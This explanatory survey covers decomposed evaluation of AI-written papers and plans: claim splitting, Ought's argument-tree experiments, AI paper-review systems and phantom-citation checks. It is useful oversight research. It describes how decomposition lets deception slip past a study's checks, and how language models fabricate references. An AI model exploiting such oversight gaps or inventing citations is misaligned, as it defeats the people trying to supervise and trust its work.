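# Decomposed evaluation of AI-generated plans and research papers

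## What decomposed evaluation is and how it was first tested

In decomposed evaluation, someone splits a long piece of work into small pieces, a judge checks each piece separately, and a fixed rule combines the verdicts. When the work is a text, the pieces are usually claims. A claim is a single statement, true or false, that a judge can understand and check on its own. In holistic evaluation, the usual alternative, the judge considers the whole work and gives one verdict, as when a referee reads a paper and recommends that a journal reject it. The judge in either method may be a person or an AI model.

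The method has two origins. *What we do and why* (2019), an update from the small non-profit Ought, describes tests with human participants that began in March 2019. Ought hoped that people could one day use the method to supervise AI systems that knew more than they did. A few years later, language processing researchers developed a similar procedure while trying to count the factual errors in chatbots' answers. AI systems now also write research papers and draft plans. It is harder to tell whether the method works for these, because the parts of a paper or plan depend on one another far more than the sentences of a short biography do.

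### Why one reader is not enough

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided. A single reader may be unable to judge work because it is too long or too specialized, and AI output is often both. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately individual experts could check claims in deep research reports, the long surveys that AI agents compile by searching the literature. One report may contain hundreds of claims, and verifying one can take hours. The researchers gave PhD-level specialists reports on questions from fields in which they had published, and hid among the claims some whose correct labels the researchers already knew. Without assistance, the specialists labeled 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly.

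The same specialists did much better at a narrower job. When an AI verifier's verdict on a claim differed from the current label, the verifier had to submit its evidence, and the specialist only had to decide which of two justifications was stronger. Over four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. The verifiers also improved from round to round, which probably explains part of the gain. Still, the experiment suggests people answer a narrow question with the evidence in front of them far better than an open one.

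Decomposed evaluation tries to turn large judgements into smaller, easier questions. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give splitting hard-to-supervise tasks into easier ones as an example of how scalable oversight might work for AI-written research. They also warn that correct pieces can lead to a wrong overall conclusion if whoever combines them misjudges how far their errors are related. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, and no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output such as code and experiments.

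### Checking factual text claim by claim

The best-understood case is the long factual answer. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked language models for biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages. Annotators broke each biography into short statements that carry one piece of information apiece, about 35 of them in a typical ChatGPT answer. Other annotators then looked for support for each statement in Wikipedia. The score of an answer is a plain fraction:

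score = (claims that the source supports) ÷ (all claims in the answer)

ChatGPT averaged 58.3% and the older InstructGPT 42.5%. PerplexityAI, which could search the web, averaged 71.5%. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic version that retrieves passages from Wikipedia and uses a language model to judge whether each claim is true. For each of the three systems, the best variant came within two percentage points of the human score, but it was less reliable on individual claims.

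For this procedure to work, a judge must be able to understand each claim alone and have a source to check it against. The text's value must also depend mostly on the share of its claims that are true, because the score measures only that share.

Biographies meet the conditions fairly well, which is partly why Min and colleagues chose them. Their formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. The fit is imperfect, though, because many sentences in ordinary prose depend on their context. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) lists context independence, along with verifiability, among the properties that a claim should have. Some of the statements that the *FActScore* annotators set aside as irrelevant made sense only given an earlier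 statement that turned out to be unsupported.

The condition about value fails more often, and in ways that a claim checker cannot detect. One biography of Mary I of England in *FActScore* is almost entirely accurate, but it ends while she is still illegitimate and excluded from the succession, omitting how she was restored to it and became queen. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) deliberately constructed a worse case. They cut summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events, and had a model write them up in the new order as a continuous story. Every event in the result happens in the source, but the causes and effects are wrong. A claim-by-claim checker built on GPT-4o mini scored 50.45 at telling the accurate summaries from the shuffled ones, on a scale where 50 is chance. The same model did better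 when it read each text whole, but still scored only 64.23.

How much this matters depends on the kind of error a judge needs to detect. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared the two kinds of evaluation using the same judge model and inputs. On ASQA, a set of questions with several correct answers, half of the test answers were deliberately incomplete. Judges that split the answer into claims were 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points less accurate than judges with a holistic rubric (a written list of criteria). When judging claim by claim, two of the four models recognised no more than 16% of the incomplete answers as incomplete. On TruthfulQA, where the bad answers are common misconceptions that contradict the reference, splitting the answer was at least as good as the rubric for every model.

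A judge can also split the reference answer into claims and look for each of them in the candidate. This method caught most of the omissions. Its accuracy on ASQA ranged from 86.75% to 97.5% across three models, compared with 69.75% to 85% for the holistic rubric with the same models. Zhang built the labels for that test mechanically, but splitting the reference answer also did slightly better than the rubric on 60 answers that Zhang labelled by hand to a looser standard of completeness. The method needs a complete reference answer, which doesn't exist for a paper reporting something new.

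Papers can also fail the condition about value in another way. If thirty-nine of a paper's forty claims are true, it scores 97.5%, but the paper is worthless if the false claim is the measurement on which its conclusion rests. Plans can fail all three conditions. Whether a step is feasible depends on the results of earlier steps, so a judge often cannot assess it in isolation from them. No reference work records what will happen when someone carries out the plan, and one impossible step can make all the feasible steps around it useless.

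### Ought's experiments with human judges

Ought started instead with arguments, whose parts depend on one another, and asked whether judges who each saw only a fragment could together reach the right verdict. This was part of a wider idea it called factored cognition, in which many people, each with little time and context, together do thinking that none of them could do alone. At first, participants split up tasks to carry them out. In 2019 Ought switched to splitting up the evaluation of finished answers, partly because checking is often easier than doing, as with a Sudoku, and partly because splitting up tasks had produced extremely large trees of sub-tasks.

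In the first version of Ought's experiment, a judge had to decide what a Pitchfork music review thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review gave rival answers, one honest and the other meant to deceive. The rules forbade lying about what the text said or where, so the judge could trust only the quotations. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions, and each question started a new contest in front of a new judge. The resulting trees of questions stayed large. One ran for more than two months without reaching a verdict, even after 22 participants had worked through 195 assignments on 42 sub-questions. In October 2019 Ought wrote that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably, and that play had not produced the good questioning strategies it had hoped for.

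For the next experiment, reported in Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), William Saunders, Ben Rachbach and three colleagues used short arguments fixed in advance. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a root claim about it, for instance that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false, and this rating served as the ground truth. The expert then built a claim tree to support the root claim, whether it was true or not. A depth-2 tree has subclaims under the root claim and quotes from the review under each subclaim. A depth-1 tree has quotes directly under the root claim, and a depth-0 tree has only the root claim. A different expert added rebuttals, which also had to be quotes.

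Each judge saw only one step of a tree, not the review or the other steps. Some judges read the root claim and its subclaims and estimated how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others read one subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely the subclaim was. At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined their answers into one number by taking a percentile. For example, the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%. A step passed if this number was above a threshold.

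The verdict on the tree followed the weakest-link rule, under which a work passes only if every one of its parts passes. The rule suits arguments, since a single bad inference is enough to ruin one, and it suited Ought, which cared most about not accepting false claims. The price is that good arguments fail as well. If a sound step passes with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, a sound tree of *k* steps passes with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. With four steps and *p* = 0.9 that is 0.66, and with twenty steps it is 0.12. (Other rules for combining verdicts trade these errors differently.)

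Ought collected 2,722 judgments and analysed the 49 trees that had at least four judgments on every step. Twenty-four of the root claims were true and 25 were false. The depth-2 versions of the trees had 207 steps, about four per tree. Judges who saw only a root claim could not tell whether it was true, and their median answer was 50% for both true and false claims. Any success judges had with the larger trees therefore came from the arguments.

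The three measures below describe that success at depth 2. Precision is the fraction of accepted claims that are true, recall is the fraction of true claims that the procedure accepts, and accuracy is the fraction of all verdicts that are right.

| Percentile of judgments | Threshold for a step | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
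| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Ought called the method brittle, and the top row shows its best case. Ought chose the settings for that row after seeing the data, by searching for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall with precision above 80%. With these settings, the procedure accepted eleven trees, ten of which had true root claims. Accepting one more tree with a false root claim would have lowered precision to 0.83. The more ordinary-looking settings in the lower rows gave accuracy of 0.55 to 0.59, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every tree.

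The settings that worked were also odd, because they used the 1st percentile of seven or eight judgments, which is nearly the lowest. A tree therefore failed as soon as almost any one of its roughly thirty judgments was very low. Judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read, even when it was false. Under those conditions, the most sceptical judgment seems to have been more informative than the typical one.

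### How false claims got through

For a closer look at the errors Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, at which nine false claims passed. One of them was about a film that China had banned. The root claim was that the reviewer was glad to see the film's political statement reach the world in spite of the ban. It had four subclaims:

- the reviewer stresses what the film has to say politically about Chinese history;
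- the reviewer stresses its criticism of Chinese Communism;
- the reviewer describes its politically charged reception;
- the reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

None of these shows what the reviewer was glad about, though a quick reader might think they settle the matter. The reviewer was glad about the film's artistic treatment of history, not the political statement. The error is in the inference from the subclaims to the root claim, and the judges who were shown exactly that inference missed it. The rebutting expert could not point it out either, because a rebuttal had to be a quote from the review, and the review contains no sentence about a gap in the argument.

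Overlooked gaps of this kind contributed to eight of the nine false positives. Ought also traced eight, mostly the same ones, to single steps that were still too complex, where judges had to weigh fine points of phrasing or compare a quote with its rebuttal. The two causes are hard to separate because noticing missing evidence requires working out what evidence the claim would need, which is demanding even when the step is only a few lines long. Smaller steps would presumably help but make the trees larger.

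A less common problem was evidence that misleads out of context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", but meant that they were immature adults. In Ought's notation, the claim S had a probability above 0.6 given the quote *q*, but below 0.1 given *q* and the whole text *t*. The details that corrected the impression, such as one character being a college graduate, were scattered across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal quote could hold only about 200.

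Twelve true claims failed at the same settings, six of them for the related reason that the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a reviewer may make it clear that a film is good by spending a paragraph on the heroine's small humiliations, without saying so in any one sentence. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the trees also contributed substantially to eight of the twelve failures.

The experiment has other weaknesses, most of which Ought lists. Ought's own employees wrote the claims, and they knew the purpose of the study and had instructions to choose claims that a depth-2 tree could support well. Some participants judged several steps of the same tree. Depth 2 also did not clearly beat depth 1, where the best settings gave precision of 0.82 and accuracy of 0.65, even though some of the depth-2 judges had more text to work from. The data therefore show that people who see only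 fragments can catch some bad arguments, but not that splitting an argument further helps, which it would have to do for the method to work on texts much longer than a film review. Ought had ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and moved on to Elicit, which was then a tool for forecasters.

### A later test with AI doing the splitting

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried a related scheme in which a model, GPT-5-mini, split each question into sub-tasks, nearly nine on average, and answered them. It passed about a fifth of the sub-tasks, those where its confidence was low, to lay participants and then combined all the answers. The team used only the questions on which the model had the least confidence, usually the bottom tenth of a dataset, so the results for single datasets are based on few questions.

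Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on factual search questions and by 25 on questions about long texts. It fell by 41.7 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but that figure comes from at most about fifteen questions, and the participants were not scientists. Accuracy did not change on three datasets that ask whether someone is being deceptive. For these, the model had split up the subject matter of the conversations. Given an exchange about gardening, it produced sub-tasks about the gardening advice, but none about whether the assistant giving it was behaving suspiciously. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) states that "the evaluation objective disappeared at the decomposition step". Participants could therefore answer every sub-task correctly without considering whether anyone was being deceptive.

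## Splitting a research paper into claims

Ought's experts wrote out their claims and subclaims by hand before any judge saw them. But a research paper consists of prose, tables and figures, so someone has to turn it into a list of claims before anyone can check it in parts. Nobody checks a claim that the list omits, and if the list distorts a claim, a judge can reach the right verdict on a claim that isn't in the paper.

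### From a paper to a list

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *FactReview*, describe a system, first released in April 2026, that reviews machine learning papers claim by claim. It begins by converting the paper into structured text that keeps the section boundaries, tables, equations and the location of each result. A language model then extracts the claims. A later revision of the paper includes the instructions for this step, which come down to six rules:

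1. Keep the checkable claims that affect the paper's contribution or the validity of its findings.
2. Split a statement if its parts need different evidence.
3. Merge statements that repeat the same claim.
4. Preserve the conditions that limit a claim's scope, such as the dataset or the group of patients.
5. Mark the claims that are central to the contribution.
6. Name the evidence that each claim needs.

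The model also has to record where each claim appears, and must not infer results that are absent from the paper.

Under the second rule, a sentence can stay whole if one piece of evidence would settle all of it, even if it could be divided further. A sentence that reports a result and also explains it must be split, because a table can show the result, but the explanation usually needs its own experiment.

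Splitting a claim can be enough to expose an overstatement. The 2019 CompGCN paper claims that its neural network for graph data outperforms earlier methods on three tasks. An ordinary AI review largely accepted this. FactReview split the claim by task, and it held for two. On the third, graph classification, the paper itself reports 89.0% for CompGCN and 92.6% for the best earlier method. FactReview also ran the code, but checking the paper's results for each task would have been enough to find the problem.

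The fifth rule matters because the lists are long. The 60 papers for which Xu and colleagues' annotators made complete lists have about 122 claims each, most of them minor. Unless the lists mark which claims are important, an AI reviewer can easily spend its effort on minor ones. According to *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026), human reviewers weigh the main text and the appendix differently, but recent language models treat the paper as one unit and fill their reviews with problems from the supplementary material. The human and AI reviews compared came from different papers and years, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

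### A good split and a bad one

Suppose that a paper on speech recognition contains this (invented) sentence: "On clips shorter than ten seconds, our model makes 18% fewer errors than the baseline, and most of the gain comes from the new noise filter." It has a qualifier, a comparison and an explanation. Under FactReview's rules it would become two claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
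| On clips shorter than ten seconds, the model makes 18% fewer errors than the baseline (central). | Error rates of both systems on the same short clips |
| On clips shorter than ten seconds, the noise filter accounts for most of the model's reduction in errors relative to the baseline. | The model's error rate on those clips with the filter switched off |

A careless split might produce four:

- The authors tested the model on clips shorter than ten seconds.
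- The model makes 18% fewer errors.
- The model has a new noise filter.
- The noise filter reduces errors.

The second claim omits the original sentence's condition and comparison. If the improvement over all clips is only 3%, a judge who looks at the overall figure will reject a claim that was true as originally written. A judge who finds the row for short clips will accept it, and anyone who reads only the verdict will think the model is 18% better at everything. The fourth claim omits the word "most", so it would be true even if the filter produced only a tenth of the gain, which would make the original sentence false. The other two claims are trivial, but they would raise any score that measures the share of true claims.

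How much context a claim needs is partly a matter of judgement. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) propose that missing context matters only if restoring it would change the verdict. To test this, they write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, look for evidence on both versions, and compare the results. In the example, restoring "on clips shorter than ten seconds" changes the verdict if the model does worse on long clips. The drawback is that evaluators may discover the omission only after they have done the checking. Their criteria don't include how small a claim is, because splitting has no natural end, and even "California has banned plastic bags" could still yield "California exists".

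Researchers disagree about how strictly to check explanations. *SciLens* (2026) describes a system for checking scientific claims against tables and other evidence. It treats words such as "all", "only" and "every" as strict requirements but is lenient about explanations, because a table can show that a method ranks first without showing why. It would probably accept the invented sentence as long as the 18% was right. FactReview is stricter and requires a controlled comparison whenever a paper credits an effect to a particular component. This requirement caught an error in a paper on generating 3D city scenes, which said that one module contributed most to image quality. In the paper's own results, removing that module worsened the quality score by 4.49 points, while removing a different one worsened it by 15.38.

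*CREDENCE* (2026) includes a case where separating the causal part of a claim helped. Two versions of a claim about a gene variant list the same two biochemical effects, but in one the variant delays the degeneration of certain neurons, and in the other it causes the degeneration. A checker that read each version whole accepted both, although only one was labeled "supported". When it was given the parts separately, it rejected the degeneration part of the wrong version. However, the split dropped a detail found in both versions, that the neurons were grown from stem cells. This did no harm here, but a similar omission could in another case.

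*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that would guarantee that splitting a claim preserves its truth. It describes the experimental evidence on whether splitting helps as mixed. As a remedy, *The Warrant Gap* (2026) proposes using the parts to look for evidence but judging that evidence against the whole claim.

### How many claims a paper has

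The number of claims found in a paper depends heavily on how they are extracted. Sina Booeshaghi, Laura Luebbert and Lior Pachter built OpenEval, which they describe in *Science should be machine-readable* (2026), and applied it to everything published by the biology journal eLife. According to the Good Science Project's *We can create the future of science right now*, it used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to extract 1.96 million claims from 16,087 manuscripts. That is about 122 claims per manuscript, which OpenEval then grouped into about 19 results. In a separate project, described in eLife's *Exploring AI’s potential for improving research engagement*, the neuroscientist Zachary Mainen extracted 173 claims from ten eLife papers, or about 17 each. One method can therefore find about seven times as many claims as another in the same kind of paper, so a figure such as "95% of claims supported" means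 little unless the reader knows which method was used.

Mainen's version also records which claims depend on which. If claim A requires claim B and B fails, then A fails too. A plain list omits these dependencies, and they are often hard to see in the paper's prose. *Claim Graphs for eLife Neuroscience Papers* (2026), the report on the project, gives the example of a headline finding that depends on a parameter choice two levels down. FactReview marks which claims are central, but that doesn't solve the problem, because the parameter choice may look like a minor detail.

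### How well models find claims and evidence

*Can AI Validate Science?* (Javaji, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports an early test called CLAIM-BENCH. Four PhD students marked the claims and supporting evidence in 100 AI and machine learning papers from 2024, and six models then tried to find the same passages. The evaluation covered more than 300 claim-evidence pairs. The table shows each model's best F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when precision and recall are both high. The last row shows how well two sets of annotators agreed on 30 of the papers.

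| | Claims | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Gemini-Exp-1114 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Human annotators | 0.76 | 0.66 |

Both people and models found evidence harder to locate than claims. A claim is usually easy to recognize, but the evidence for it may be in a table ten pages later, and several passages may be reasonable choices.

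Javaji and colleagues also compared three ways of prompting. The first had the model find claims, evidence and conclusions in a single pass. The second used three passes to find all the claims, then all the evidence, then the conclusions. The third went through the claims one by one and searched the whole paper for evidence on each. Dividing the work increased recall, particularly for long papers, where the single pass missed more. It also produced many more claim-evidence pairs, some of them probably spurious. Claude returned 174 pairs with three passes and 639 with the one-by-one method. The one-by-one method was the slowest overall. With LLaMA it often took more than 20 minutes, whereas GPT-4-Turbo needed less than 200 seconds for a single pass.

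All six models are now old, and newer ones do much better at finding claims. In *Large Language Models for Reviewing Research Papers*, a bachelor's thesis by Simeonova (2026), Gemini 3 Flash found the primary claims of machine learning papers with a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.75. Most of its errors came from splitting claims too finely or misclassifying them. FactReview, using GPT-5.5, reached an F1 of 0.84 on the 60 papers with complete reference lists of claims. OpenAI's general-purpose agent Codex reached 0.85 and a single call to GPT-5.5 reached 0.79, so dividing the work still helps a little. The annotators made these lists by correcting and adding to candidates from FactReview's pipeline, which may have raised its score.

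On this measure, models may already be more thorough than people. Ten graduate students with reviewing experience read 36 of the papers and found, on average, 68.3% of the claims in a combined human and AI list, while FactReview found 88.1%. But the students accepted only 72.6% of the additional claims FactReview found, so some of its apparent thoroughness came from claims they rejected. The Transmitter's *The next unit of science* reports a similar gap for OpenEval, which assessed 93% of the claims in a manuscript, while human reviewers assessed 68%.

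Finding a claim is easier than recording it with its conditions. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (Tan, D'Souza and Auer, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and four open-weight models on 52 papers from five fields. The average F1 was about 0.65 for single facts, such as the sample size or the statistical method. It fell to about 0.42 when the models had to combine related facts, such as two variables with the method, conditions and effect size. Some drop is unavoidable because a combined record counts as correct only if every field is right. But the models also often lost the same connections that were lost in the careless split of the speech recognition sentence.

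Better extraction also doesn't guarantee better verdicts. FactReview and Codex were about equally good at finding claims, but of the claims that annotators considered flawed or questionable across 300 papers, Codex labelled 15.3% as supported, compared with 6.8% for FactReview. Most of that difference must come from how the two systems check claims.

### Linking criticisms to claims

A reviewer's criticism is more useful when it is clear which claim it disputes. *CLAIMCHECK* (Ou, Walden and colleagues, 2025) studied this using 41 rejected submissions to the machine learning conference NeurIPS and 60 of their reviews. Experts picked out 168 criticisms that disputed a paper's claims, excluding complaints about things like unclear writing. They then linked each criticism to the claims it disputed, choosing from a list GPT-4o had extracted or adding their own. They found no claim to link for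 48 of the criticisms, and linked the other 120 to a total of 154 disputed claims.

GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and o1 attempted the same task, and all agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another. Agreement among the experts was also low. In a pilot on five papers, their F1 was 0.29 when they had to choose exactly the same claims and 0.46 with partial credit for similar wording. A model's low score is therefore partly due to the task having no single right answer. For example, a criticism of an experiment may bear on the result, the explanation and the sentence in the abstract that combines them.

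The models had more trouble when they had to find the weakness themselves. When given a claim that a reviewer had disputed, they produced a criticism that differed from the reviewer's more than 80% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. A different criticism may still be valid, but Ou and colleagues found that many of the models' criticisms were generic, and that the models sometimes wrongly stated that the paper did not discuss the claim.

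In a more recent small pilot by eLife and the company QED Science, software attached reviewers' comments to a tree of the paper's claims. The reviewers marked about 80% of the attachments as accurate, though the software left a number of comments unattached. This figure isn't comparable with those from *CLAIMCHECK*, because approving a suggested link is easier than picking the same one independently.

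### Splitting the criticism instead

Reviewers also make mistakes about what a paper contains. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) checks for these by splitting the criticism rather than the paper. One reviewer complained that a method was hard to reproduce because the authors had tested it only on Gopher, a model that is not publicly available. The reviewer assumed that the paper contained no tests on other models, but an appendix reports results with a public one.

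In PremiseCheck, GPT-5.5 rewrites the comment as one to six premises, including unstated ones, without seeing the paper. Jev, a much cheaper model that outputs only an estimate of the probability that a statement is true, then checks each premise against the paper, or against general knowledge where the paper can't settle it. The comment receives the score of its least probable premise, a graded form of the weakest-link rule.

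Song and colleagues tested this on 9,267 comments about 217 papers. Each score below is the percent chance that a system rates a randomly chosen mistaken comment as less credible than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would score 50.

| Field of the reviews | GPT-5.5, whole comment | Jev, whole comment | PremiseCheck | Cost of PremiseCheck relative to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 63.2 | 49.9 | 63.0 | 51% |
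| Machine learning | 66.9 | 61.2 | 68.7 | 47% |
| Natural sciences | 67.8 | 58.7 | 67.5 | 47% |

PremiseCheck did not beat a single holistic verdict from GPT-5.5. None of the differences between the two methods is statistically significant, and neither is very accurate. Splitting comments into premises let a weak judge, Jev, match GPT-5.5 at about half the price (roughly 1.1 cents per comment instead of 2.2 for the language processing reviews). The saving depends on using Jev. When GPT-5.5 checked the same premises, it was no more accurate than Jev, and the procedure cost 3.1 times as much as the holistic verdict.

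The price advantage also disappears when someone checks all the comments in a finished review together, because GPT-5.5 then reads the paper only once. For the language processing reviews, the holistic method scored 67.8 this way at 7.7% of its original cost, and PremiseCheck scored 69.0 at 20%, again without a significant difference. Averaging the two rankings raised the score to 71.5, significantly better than the holistic method alone, so the two methods seem to catch partly different errors. PremiseCheck also shows a human reader which premise looks false. An editor who read the three most suspicious comments on each paper would find an error in 40% of the papers that had one with PremiseCheck, compared with 29% with the holistic method.

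Splitting caused many of PremiseCheck's mistakes. Three annotators examined a sample of its failures and traced 58% of the false alarms in the language processing reviews to premises that added to, redirected or blurred what the reviewer had written. The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. On the machine learning reviews, PremiseCheck scored 60.8 with its original prompt and 68.7 with one instructing GPT-5.5 to keep only what the reviewer had asserted or directly presupposed. That set has only 216 comments, so the exact gain is uncertain, but the measured gain is several times larger than any difference in the table between PremiseCheck and the holistic verdict.

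## Checking the citations

Citations are among the easiest parts of a paper to check separately, because each one names the source to check it against. A judge can ask four questions about a citation:

1. Does the cited work exist?
2. Are its details, such as the authors and year, right?
3. Does it support the sentence that cites it?
4. Is it the work that the sentence ought to cite?

The questions get harder in that order. A program can look up a title in seconds, but deciding what a paper should cite requires knowing what else has been published.

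### Looking up a reference

A phantom reference is a bibliography entry for a publication that does not exist. Language models produce them by combining plausible titles with the names of real researchers and journals. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models from 2024 and 2025 for references on computer science topics. Between 14% and 95% of the references were invalid, depending on the model.

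To find phantom references, a checker extracts each title from the bibliography and searches databases for the closest match. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, measured the closeness of two titles with this formula:

similarity = 1 − (character edits that turn one title into the other) ÷ (length of the longer title)

They flagged a reference when no title in their databases scored at least 0.9. A 60-character title could therefore differ from its match by up to six characters without being flagged, which allows for typing errors.

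Xu and colleagues used a similar threshold on 2.2 million references in published conference papers, and most of the flags were false alarms. Sixteen assistants spent about a month checking 2,530 flagged references by hand and found that 1,301 were real publications, 490 were websites or other non-academic sources, and 739 (29%) were invalid. The same program had done far better on the lists written by models, where 98% of a sample of flags were right. About half of the references in those lists were invalid, compared with roughly one in 3,000 in the published papers. Even a false-alarm rate below 0.1% produces more false alarms than detections when nearly every reference is real.

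Ready-made tools raise false alarms much more often than that. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. Of these references, 33 were bad, including both phantom references and real works with wrong details.

| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Real references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
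| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker caught all but one of the bad references but also flagged half of the real ones. At those error rates, a set of 1,000 containing four phantom references would produce about 500 false alarms. Three documents are too few to estimate the rates precisely, but the causes Badalova and Mayr name, such as errors in reading PDFs and gaps in the databases, are common.

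Phantom references can also pass a look-up. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accepted a reference if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, because some real works leave no other trace. But a phantom reference that several authors have copied can pass this test too. *GhostCite*, for example, describes a paper that cites a 2018 article on detecting sabotaged computer chips. Google Scholar lists the article because other papers cite it, but the journal's archive does not contain it.

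Asking a model whether a reference is real does not replace looking it up. *GhostCite* tested 13 models on 100 references, half of them invalid, and their average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The study enabled web search through an intermediary service, but the search may not have worked fully, so the result is weak evidence about newer models that search properly.

### Checking the details

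A stricter checker compares every field of a reference. *CiteAudit* (2026), a set of references for testing such checkers, labels a real-world entry correct only if its title, authors, venue, year and other key details all match scholarly records.

Some of the errors that citation checking finds are harmless. *GhostCite* describes sixteen papers that give the same wrong title for a well-known paper on the AugMix method, probably because a conference website's "cite" button supplied it, but a reader could still find the paper. Other errors look more like a model invented them. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, describes a citation with a real title and the correct venue but entirely the wrong authors, all of them prominent in the field. A checker that compares only titles would accept that citation.

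There is no sharp line between a real work cited with wrong details and a phantom reference. Sakai and colleagues count an entry as a phantom if it differs from the nearest real paper in at least two key details, such as title and authors. Mismatched authors seem to be especially revealing. The checker in *Hallucination Detector* (2026) flagged 94 of 100 known phantom references from NeurIPS papers, mostly because the authors did not match. The test included no genuine references, so it doesn't show how often the checker flags those by mistake. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, trained a classifier that uses only the text of a reference. Given one phantom and one real reference from a model not included in its training data, it would rate the phantom as more suspicious about 83% of the time. That is accurate enough to help decide which references to look up first, but not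 to justify accusing anyone.

### How common phantom references are

The largest counts all show an increase by 2025. One of them is an audit of biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*, described here from Badalova and Mayr's summary.

| Count | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 language processing papers, 2024–2025 | Phantom references in 0.28% of papers in 2024 and 2.59% in 2025 |
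| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 AI and security papers, 2020–2025 | Invalid references in 0.89% of papers on average in 2020–2024 and 1.61% in 2025 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million preprints and journal articles, 2020–2025 | Phantom references made up 0.21% to 1.91% of all references by August 2025, depending on the archive |
| Topaz and colleagues | About 2.5 million biomedical papers, 2023–2026 | Phantom references in one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026 |

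Sakai and colleagues used a program to flag 2,950 papers, then confirmed by hand that 295 of them contained a phantom reference. Only 5% of papers with a single flag contained one, compared with 77% of papers with four or more. The true number is probably higher than 295, because the initial search covered only references that mentioned arXiv or a language processing conference.

Xu and colleagues also confirmed their cases by hand. To estimate how many invalid references their program had missed, they examined 400 it had accepted and found none that were invalid. But that result is still compatible with an error rate of about 0.75%, or some 16,000 missed references among 2.2 million.

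Zhao and colleagues estimated the total number of phantom references without identifying individual ones. They measured the share of references that matched nothing in the databases and subtracted the same share from before language models came into use. False alarms caused by garbled titles or obscure sources occur in both periods and should cancel out. However, if anything else made references harder to match, the method would count the additional failures as phantom references too. They extended the trend from August to the end of 2025 and estimated 146,932 phantom references for the year across arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central.

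The arXiv figures imply a much bigger problem than the conference counts. On arXiv, 0.39% of references were phantom, and papers there have about 30 references each, so 100 papers would contain about 12 phantom references. In *GhostCite*, fewer than two papers in 100 had any invalid reference in 2025. Peer review may explain part of the gap, since arXiv accepts papers without it, and differences in method may explain the rest.

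Topaz told the journalist 林 (*AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, 2026) that false alarms were the main technical difficulty in the *Lancet* audit and that the final system was 91% accurate. The 91% presumably applies to the references the system flagged, because a 9% error rate across all 97 million checked would mean almost nine million mistakes.

Citations seem to be much worse in papers written mainly by AI. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes a conference where every paper had an AI model as its main author. An automatic web search flagged at least one reference in 142 of the 253 complete submissions (56%). The organizers don't report checking the flags by hand, and a search that wrongly flagged only 1% of real references would still flag about a quarter of papers with 30 references. That error rate is too low to explain the 56%,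 though, and the Chain-of-Evidence audit of AI-written papers reports up to 21% phantom references.

### Rules on phantom references

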